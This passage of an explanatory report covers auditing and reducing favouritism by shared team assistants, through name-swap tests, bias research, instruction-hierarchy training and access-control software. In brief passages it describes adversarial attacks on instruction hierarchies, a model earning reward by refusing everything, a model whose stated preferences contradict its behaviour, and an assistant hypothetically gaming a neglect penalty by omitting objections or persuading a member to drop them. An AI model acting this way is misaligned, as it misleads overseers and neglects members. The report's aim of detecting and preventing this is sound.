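The assistant may also grant one member's requests but take longer to complete them. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) measures how much longer an agent takes on shared machines than it would alone. A team could make the same comparison for each member's requests. The paper traces uneven delays to causes such as queues and the way software assigns work to machines, so a member's longer waits may come from poor scheduling rather than bias in the language model.

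A log that records only whether the assistant answered would miss differences in the quality of its answers. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, found that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, gave poorer answers to questions written in less favoured dialects of English, and that typing errors widened the gap.

### Swapping names, roles and writing style

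It is hard to tell from logs whether an assistant's treatment of a member reflects who they are or the merits of what they ask for. A paired test can separate the two by giving the assistant the same dispute twice and changing only who makes each request. For example, Ana wants the morning and Chloe the afternoon in one version, and they swap in the other.

Suppose an auditor runs 40 disputes this way. In 28, the assistant picks the same option both times, so the names made no difference. In ten it sides with Ana both times, and in two it sides with Chloe both times. If neither name had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.9 per cent of the time. The test takes 80 runs, which a team could finish in an afternoon, while gathering similar evidence from weekly decisions could take a year.

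The two versions should differ in only one respect. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that sort emergency patients by urgency, changes a patient's gender and name together in its main test. In separate tests, it changes the gender while keeping the name, or replaces the name with another typical of the same gender and race. These tests help show whether a model reacts to gender or to a particular name.

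*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) also swaps credentials and wording. In one case, a model changed its advice on a share from "buy" to "hold" when the same figures came from a retail investor's blog instead of a top analyst at JP Morgan. In a team, changing someone's role should not affect the choice of a meeting time unless the agreed rule gives that role the final say.

Writing style is harder to swap without changing the meaning. Harvey and colleagues examined a dataset of tweets in African American English that online workers had rewritten in standard American English. The workers often made the tweets more formal, and in more than 10 per cent of pairs the rewrite had fewer swear words than the original. A model that treats the two versions differently might therefore be reacting to the swearing and not the dialect. Harvey and colleagues instead generate questions for the audit and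 apply to them features of each dialect that linguists have documented.

The auditor should also reverse the order of the two requests, since order alone can decide which one a model follows. A further control is to remove the names from both requests, because *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) finds that most of the conformity measured in peer-pressure tests appears even without a speaker. If the assistant chooses the morning just as often when no name is attached to that request, its choice is little evidence of Ana's influence.

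Bachmann and colleagues suggest another comparison, in which the auditor leaves out one person's wish. Stating a wish should never leave someone worse off than staying silent, and an auditor can count how often it does. Leaving out everyone's wishes is also useful, because an assistant that ignored all its members would pass any test based on swapping names.

A team should run these tests on a copy of its actual assistant, including the instructions and memory, to keep invented disputes out of the real records. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that one form of excessive agreement with users depends on how people access the model. Researchers mostly use a programming interface, so their results may not hold for the product the team uses. The paper also notes that two existing tests of sycophancy ranked Gemini at opposite ends, so a team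 shouldn't rely on a single measure of favouritism.

### Which speakers models favour

Yang and colleagues suggest that models may favour assertive wording or roles that appear often, but they didn't test this. Other researchers have tested parts of the idea, mostly with statements of fact.

Confident wording seems to help. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) measured how readily 16 models accepted information expressed in different ways. Commands, formal statements and appeals to authority were among the most persuasive forms, while weak statements and questions were among the least. If the same holds for requests, "Book the afternoon" would work better than "Could we maybe try the afternoon?", and polite or junior members would be at a disadvantage.

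An assistant may give more weight to a view it hears directly than to one a colleague passes on. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with mistaken opinions much more often after "I believe" than after "They believe". The speaker's claimed expertise made little difference, which seems to conflict with the finding about appeals to authority. An assistant that learns only from Ana that Chloe disagrees may therefore underrate Chloe's objection.

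Repetition can also help. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting claims about fictional people, places and products. The models generally preferred claims from governments and newspapers to those from individuals, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. Extra training reduced this effect by up to 79.2 per cent. A colleague who posts the same request four times might gain a similar advantage, especially if the assistant's software retrieves all four messages.

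Whether an assistant favours earlier or later instructions depends on the model. When Laddha and colleagues put conflicting instructions in separate messages, the model followed the later one more often in 16 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. All the Qwen 3 models favoured the later message, while the gpt-oss models slightly favoured the earlier one. A team therefore can't assume that speaking first or last will always help.

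Results on gender also differ. Schuster and colleagues found only weak effects, with most models slightly preferring claims from women, older people and people with academic titles. *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (2025) studied cases in which two speech models at first refused every speaker. When the speakers objected over four more turns, older men most often got the decision changed and young women least often. A paired test that stopped after the first reply would have found no bias, so some tests should include a member who objects.

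The evidence on dialect is more consistent. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. The models rated African American English less favourably, and the gap generally grew when the two versions were shown together. This is worrying for shared assistants, which often read several people's messages at once. However, the tweets came from the dataset that Harvey and colleagues criticise, so some of the gap may reflect formality or swearing rather than dialect. The study also didn't test whether dialect affects whose request a model grants.

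Dialect can also affect whether the assistant understands a question. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English and rewrote them in other dialects. With African American and Singaporean English, accuracy fell by 5 to 20 percentage points, depending on the test and the model. Any rewording would probably lower accuracy somewhat, because the comparison includes only questions the models first got right. An assistant may also change how someone sounds when it drafts text for them. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested favored continuing in standard English even when the user wrote in African American English.

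None of these experiments followed a real team, so they can't show whether Chloe's assistant favours Ana. They are most useful for choosing what to swap in the team's own tests.

### Who runs the audit and who sees it

The assistant shouldn't audit itself. When Schuster and colleagues asked models which sources they found more credible, the stated preference was the opposite of the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. An assistant could deny favouring Ana and still side with her. The assistant can help find messages, but a person should check a sample of what it finds and misses.

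Dana is also a poor choice of auditor if she wins most of the disputes or wrote the assistant's instructions. In a company, the auditor could be an employee representative or someone from another department. A family may have no suitable outsider, but its members can take turns auditing and check one another's counts. Harvey and colleagues' method only requires sending messages to the chatbot, so one member who suspects a problem could run a paired test without anyone's permission.

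Harvey and colleagues stress that audits don't produce accountability on their own, and that independent auditors are better placed to publish what they find. A team should decide beforehand who must respond to a bad result and by when. They might correct the records, give someone back the turns the assistant wrongly denied them, or change the assistant's instructions.

The audit can also expose the person it is supposed to protect. To show that the assistant ignored Chloe, someone has to collect her objections in one place, perhaps including some she made privately. If Dana saw that table, it would show her who disagrees with her most often. Removing names wouldn't help much in a team of eight, where everyone knows who wanted the afternoon. Adding random errors to the figures, as some organisations do to protect individuals in published statistics, would hide the neglect as well as Chloe's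 identity.

A team can better protect its members' privacy by starting with invented disputes, which require nobody's private messages. For the log audit, the auditor needs to know what each member wanted and what the outcome was, but usually not why they wanted it. Each member should see their own record first, while the rest of the team sees only how many times the assistant broke the rule. The auditor should ask Chloe before showing anyone else the decisions that identify her, unless the team agreed on wider access before the audit began. If she refuses, the auditor can still correct the assistant's instructions and records without saying whose complaint led to the change.

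## Attempts to change the behaviour: training and external checks

If an audit shows that the assistant keeps overlooking Chloe, a developer can train the model differently or add an external check, which is ordinary software outside the model that enforces who may give instructions, see information or approve actions. Most published work on both approaches deals with rank and permissions, and much less of it helps team members of equal standing who share an assistant for months.

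### Training models to respect ranks

Wallace and colleagues introduced instruction-hierarchy training in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked messages by role, with the system message first, the user's message second and tool outputs, such as web search results, last. If the system message tells the model to keep a PIN secret and a user asks for it, the trained model should refuse.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer OpenAI training set based on the same idea. Its rule starts with every possible reply and goes through the roles from highest to lowest, keeping only the replies that satisfy each role's instructions. It skips a role if no reply would be left. During training, a second model writes messages designed to make the model being trained break a higher-ranking instruction, and a short program checks whether they succeeded. Some tasks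 count a refusal as a failure, because the model could otherwise earn rewards by refusing everything.

This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Its score against people who kept adapting their attacks rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent. The model became slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71 to 66 per cent.

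These methods don't give Ana or Chloe priority over the other. Both write in the user role, and if no booking can satisfy both, following the rule as written means skipping that role and dropping both requests. The checking programs work because a higher-ranking instruction determines the right answer in advance. There is no such answer when two users have equal rank, unless the team supplies a rule.

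Later work adds more levels or harder conflicts. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, so the model must learn which level takes priority in each of ten pairs. One level, "per-user configuration", ranks above the user's messages. Chloe's saved settings would therefore rank above what she types today, but they would have the same rank as Ana's settings.

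*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trains models on pairs of competing tasks. In one pair, the system message contains an instruction to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user asks the model to swap the capital and small letters in the system message. *HIPO* (2026) mixes equal numbers of conflicting and compatible prompts so that the model doesn't become too cautious. Both papers still deal with conflicts between system and user.

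Zhang and colleagues explain why a fixed set of roles is too small. Developers set the roles when they train a model, but a group chat may have administrators, moderators and ordinary members, whose ranks are known only when the model is in use. Numbered tags, like those in ManyIH-Bench, let a team write its own ranking into the prompt. Zhang and colleagues built a test, but their way of generating tasks would also suit training. They assign ranks at random, so a model can't succeed by relying on the order of the text, and a program works out which instructions take priority.

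As with speakers' names, the surrounding software should add these tags itself and remove any that members type.

### Rewards built from several people's preferences

Ranking team members doesn't resolve conflicts between equals, so a developer might instead reward the model for how well it serves each person. An early method, *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) by Chakraborty and colleagues, sorts raters into groups with similar preferences and fits a separate reward model to each group. It then trains the language model to raise the average reward of whichever group is worst off.

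If a developer used this objective for the weekly dispute among Ana, Ben and Chloe, Ana and Ben would form one group and Chloe the other. If the assistant picks the morning with probability p, the first group's average reward is p and Chloe's is 1 − p. The lower of the two is highest when p is a half, so the trained assistant would toss a coin each week. Chloe would win six of 12 weeks on average, more than the four that a proportional rule would give her, because the objective does not weight groups by size.

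Coin flips are also independent of each other, so Chloe could still lose most weeks through bad luck. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar example to distinguish two training goals. If a coin flip decides which of two people gets everything, their average results are equal, but each flip leaves one of them with nothing. They therefore score each complete series of decisions for fairness and then average the scores, instead of averaging each person's results first.

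Newer methods let one model serve many different priorities by giving it the weight of each objective as part of its input. The older approach, as *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes it, trains a separate model for each set of weights, so a team whose weights changed every week would need a new model every week. Developers usually train a model that takes weights as input to do well on average over all possible weights, which could still leave it performing poorly for some of them. The paper proposes training on an adversarial distribution of weights instead.

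A shared assistant could combine this with the turn-taking rule. Software would supply each member's current weight under the 1/(1 + s) rule, and the model would serve them accordingly. However, the objectives in this kind of research are usually qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. For a team, the developer would need a separate reward for each member, and members would have to reveal enough about their wishes to calculate that reward.

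### Why the assistant must see the running totals

Suppose an assistant serves only Ana and Chloe, who disagree about ten meeting times in a row. Each time, the one who gets her preferred time has a utility of 1 and the other has 0. Whoever wins, their utilities add up to 1 and multiply to 0. If the developer scores each decision separately by either the sum or the product, every way of dividing the ten wins earns the same total reward, so the assistant learns nothing about fairness.

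The developer can instead score the totals. The fourth column of this table shows the result of multiplying the two members' totals after each decision and adding up the ten products.

| Plan | Final wins, Ana and Chloe | Product of final wins | Products after each decision, added up | Chloe's longest dry spell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana always wins | 10 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Ana wins five, then Chloe wins five | 5 and 5 | 25 | 75 | 5 |
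| They alternate, starting with Ana | 5 and 5 | 25 | 95 | 1 |

A reward based only on the final totals gives the last two plans the same score. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with higher stakes. Two countries each receive 40,000 vaccine doses over four months, but under one plan the first country gets all its doses before the second gets any, so people in the second country wait two months without protection.

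Alamdari and colleagues therefore let a developer check fairness at the end, at fixed intervals, after certain events or after every decision. They measure unfairness to one person as that person's total so far minus the average total. If this gap is measured after each of the ten decisions, the sum for Chloe is −12.5 when Ana wins the first five, but −2.5 when they alternate.

To act on any of these scores, the assistant needs to know the totals so far. If it sees only the current request, every week looks the same, and it can do no better than choose at random. The expected product of the final win totals is then 22.5 instead of 25, and about 11 per cent of the time one person ends with two wins or fewer.

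A calendar would let the assistant alternate without seeing totals, but only if nothing disrupts the rota. If the afternoon room is closed for the first four weeks, Ana gets her way each time, and a rota that gives Chloe the even weeks ends with seven wins for Ana and three for Chloe. An assistant that sees the totals can give Chloe five of the last six weeks, so that both finish with five.

Not knowing who has already benefited can matter more in a larger group. In an example by Fan and colleagues, one of n people receives a benefit at random. The agent then chooses one person to leave out while each of the others receives a benefit. If it knows who received the first one, it can leave that person out, so everyone ends up with one benefit. If it doesn't know, it has a one in n chance of choosing that person, which is 12.5 per cent in a group of eight.

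### Experiments with fair learning

Fan and colleagues designed a learning method that keeps a running total of what each person has gained so far. Before acting, the agent estimates each person's future gains after each possible action, adds them to the totals, and picks the action with the best combined result. They tested the method on a simulated taxi that served several routes but could carry only one passenger at a time. Each episode had 10,000 steps, and they averaged the results over 50 runs.

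The taxi with running totals had the highest Nash product and the second-highest average reward. A taxi that maximised a weighted sum had the highest average reward, but no set of weights led it to serve every route. When Fan and colleagues made the first taxi choose without its running totals, keeping everything else it had learned, it did worse on both measures.

Alamdari and colleagues simulated a shop that bakes 100 doughnuts, one at a time, for five customers. A doughnut goes to waste if the server offers it to someone who isn't at the counter. To score fairness at each step, they add up ln(1 + x) for all five customers, where x is the number of doughnuts that customer has received so far. The final score would be about 15.2 if each customer got 20 doughnuts, but 4.6 if one customer got all 100.

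The FairQCM method got more training out of each real decision. It also calculated what the result would have been if the customers had started with different totals, and learned from those imagined cases. It scored higher than the other learning agents, including one that had to learn what to remember.

The same method could help train a language model. A developer could reuse one conversation about the planning meeting and change only the satisfaction counts. Under the 1/(1 + s) rule, Chloe gets the afternoon if the counts for Ana, Ben and Chloe are 4, 4 and 1, and the others get the morning if the counts are 3, 3 and 4. A model that gave the same answer to both versions would not be using the record.

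Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, report policies that were fairer in several simulations with only a minor loss in performance. They also found that fairness between groups doesn't guarantee fairness between individuals, and vice versa. A developer who rewarded an assistant for treating two departments equally could therefore produce one that repeatedly ignored one particular person in each department.

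In all these experiments, the agents had only a few actions to choose from, and the simulator gave them each person's exact gains. The results support giving an assistant access to running totals, but they don't show that a language model could learn the same behaviour from months of messages. Fan and colleagues also prove that no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best Nash product in every case, unless a widely believed conjecture about computing is false. This limit matters less for a team choosing between two meeting times than for one planning hundreds of linked tasks.

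Long series of decisions cause another problem if the developer discounts later rewards, as is common in reinforcement learning. With a discount factor of 0.95 per decision, the 52nd decision counts about 7 per cent as much as the first. An assistant trained this way over a simulated year could neglect someone late in the year and lose almost no reward. Scoring each quarter separately, with the totals carried forward, would reduce this problem.

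### A simulated team for training

A developer could train an assistant on simulated teams in which each member has hidden preferences, an area of authority and a way of speaking. Some members would object plainly, while others would write "whatever suits everyone" even when they minded a great deal. Each team would face a year of decisions, some contested and some routine. Members would react to the results, and some would stop objecting after several decisions went against them.

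The reward could be T − λD, where T measures the success of the team's work, D measures neglect, and λ sets how much neglect matters. A member's shortfall is the number of contested decisions the agreed rule would have given them minus the number they won, or zero if they won at least as many. D is the largest shortfall of any member. If the rule gives Chloe four of 12 decisions and she wins one, her shortfall is three. Under majority rule she would be owed none, so the assistant would not be penalised for following a rule the team had chosen.

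The simulator would have to calculate D from members' hidden preferences. If it used the assistant's own notes, the assistant could reduce the penalty by failing to record objections. If it used what members said, the assistant could reduce the penalty by persuading Chloe to say she no longer minds.

Several parts of this environment already exist. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes UserRL, which trains agents with simulated users on tasks such as travel planning and clarifying what someone wants. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), a simulated user's preferences emerge over several sessions, and the agent earns a reward for notes that capture them. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) used MultiSessionCollab to test assistants with 60 simulated users for 60 sessions each. Sixty weekly sessions would span more than a year, although the tasks were mathematics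 and programming.

*PEARL* (2026) trains an agent on calendar conflicts over many rounds and changes the reward as the rounds progress. Early on, the agent has little information about the user's preferences, so rewarding only correct decisions would be unreliable. The training therefore also rewards it for consulting or refining its saved notes. A team assistant could likewise start by learning what each member wants, before it has to divide decisions fairly.

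MultiSessionCollab and PEARL each deal with a single user's preferences. Muses-Bench includes members who want conflicting things, but it doesn't follow them through a long series of disputes. The experiments on fair learning keep running totals but involve no conversation. A developer would have to combine these parts and add the penalty for neglect, which none of them has.

If one language model plays all the simulated members, the assistant may also learn that model's habits instead of people's. The developer should use a different model to play the members in the final test, and include members who exaggerate or pretend to have lost out. Even then, only a trial with a real team could show whether quiet people get a fairer share.

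### Software that controls access and plans replies

Ordinary software can block some leaks that training can only make less likely. *Harness-MU* adds several steps around a model without retraining it. Software first looks up what each person may see. The mediator then plans how to treat each request, and a separate call to the model answers each person using only that person's messages. Finally, a program searches each reply for protected text that the recipient isn't permitted to see, and replaces the reply with a refusal if it finds any.

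The table compares four models with and without these steps on tests from Muses-Bench. "Service" is again the share of authorised people who got the information they asked for. "Conflicts" is the share of requirements met for the highest-ranking users when requests conflicted. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Privacy without, with | Service without, with | Conflicts without, with |
|---|---|---|---|
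| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.6, 100 | 59.7, 98.9 | 87.0, 97.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 100, 100 | 71.5, 99.2 | 85.1, 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0, 100 | 69.7, 99.1 | 58.1, 92.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5, 100 | 25.7, 58.9 | 30.9, 78.1 |

Privacy was perfect in every access test, and service scores rose by 0.28 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. This rise is plausible because Yang and colleagues also found that authorised people got better service when nobody else was in the conversation.

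The perfect privacy scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the final program and the privacy score search for the same protected text. The program has therefore already removed any leak that the score could count. Both will miss a protected salary of "64,000" written as "sixty-four thousand" unless the list of protected text includes that wording. The replies were already fairly safe before the final search, with privacy scores between 93.2 and 99.8 per cent.

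In the conflict tests, the software also checks each reply with the same kind of program that calculates the score, and asks for a revision if the reply fails. This step added only 3.0 to 6.5 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the system, probably the planning and the separate replies. But only the highest-ranking users' requirements counted towards the score, so it can't show whether the assistant treated junior members any better. The mediator still settles every conflict by rank.

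Separate replies don't have to be slow, because the model can write them at the same time. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the access tests took 11 per cent less time with the extra steps than without them, although the model processed more text in total. However, the part of the system that answers Chloe never receives what Ana wrote, and the mediator would need everyone's wishes and satisfaction counts to share decisions fairly.

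*Org-Agent* has the model split a job into small tasks, record which ones depend on others and do each task after those it depends on. To plan a product launch, for example, the model might collect the engineer's progress report before it decides on a date. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised success at scheduling meetings from 37.0 to 60.2 per cent and the selection score from 63.0 to 74.2.

The model with *Org-Agent* also had smaller drops in score as groups grew. On a trend line fitted to groups of 2 to 20 users, its selection score fell by 0.35 points for each added user, compared with 1.75 without *Org-Agent*. Between the smallest and largest groups, that is a fall of about 6 points instead of 32. For meetings, the score fell by 1.67 points per added user instead of 4.58.

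The order of the tasks seems to matter less than the design suggests. When the researchers removed the dependencies between tasks, the average score on Muses-Bench fell only from 72.4 to 71.1, far above the 64.1 without *Org-Agent*. Removing most of the search and memory tools lowered the score to 67.1.

*Org-Agent* relies on the model itself to interpret and apply the rules, so it is not a strict external check. With Qwen3-32B, it helped more authorised people, but the privacy score fell from 64.3 to 47.5 per cent. A team that used it for salaries or health records would still need separate software to control access.

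### Written policies and filters

Yang and colleagues tested two simpler remedies on conflicting requests. One added to the prompt a verified list of each person's identity, role and authority, and a procedure for settling conflicts. The other removed all but the highest-ranking users before the model saw the requests. The table shows the percentage of requirements each model met.

| Model | Without and with the written policy | Without and with the filter |
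|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.7, 68.0 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.9, 81.4 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.5, 45.5 | 49.5, 64.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.2, 67.5 | 60.3, 55.2 |

Only three of the six changes are clearly larger than chance variation. The policy helped Qwen3-30B and made Claude Sonnet 4.5 worse, and the filter helped GPT-4o-mini. Yang and colleagues suggest that a filter can simplify the choice but also remove context the model needs to do the work. A team that writes a longer policy should run the same requests with and without it before assuming it helps.

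The filter would also be a poor remedy for neglect, even where it improved the score. If it removed Femi's request before the model read it, the model could not offer him a compromise or explain why he didn't get what he asked for.

### What to leave to software and what to train

Software is the better choice for anything the team can state exactly. It can confirm which account sent a message, block people from opening files they don't have permission to see, and calculate whose turn it is. A developer can also test it thoroughly. If Ana, Ben and Chloe can each have between 0 and 12 wins, there are 2,197 possible combinations, and a computer can quickly test the turn-taking program on all of them.

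No developer can test a trained model on every message that a team might write. A model that handles 1,000 invented disputes without a mistake could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3 per cent, and that estimate applies only to disputes like the ones in the test. The model might behave differently when a team member writes in another dialect or has politely accepted unfavourable decisions for six months.

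A rule-based program can't tell whether "I'd rather not, but fine" is an objection. It also can't decide that Chloe's need to collect a child should count for more than Ana's mild preference, unless somebody has written a rule for such cases. If the two have equal authority and no rule applies, the program can only use its developer's default. A trained model can ask Chloe and Ana how much the meeting time matters to them, or suggest midday.

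The model and external software can work together. The model reads the messages and drafts a record of what each member wants. Each member can correct their own part, or record an objection directly if the model missed it. If the model can't find a time that everyone accepts, the software applies the team's rule to the satisfaction counts. The software also blocks the assistant from booking the room until the entry exists, much as the software that Paliskara and colleagues tested blocked food orders until the agent had read its messages.

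Training should teach the model to recognise objections, look for compromises and follow whichever rule the team has chosen. It shouldn't teach every assistant a turn-taking rule, because the assistant would then override a team that had knowingly chosen majority rule. A team that keeps its rule in software can change it in an afternoon, without waiting for the developer to retrain the model.
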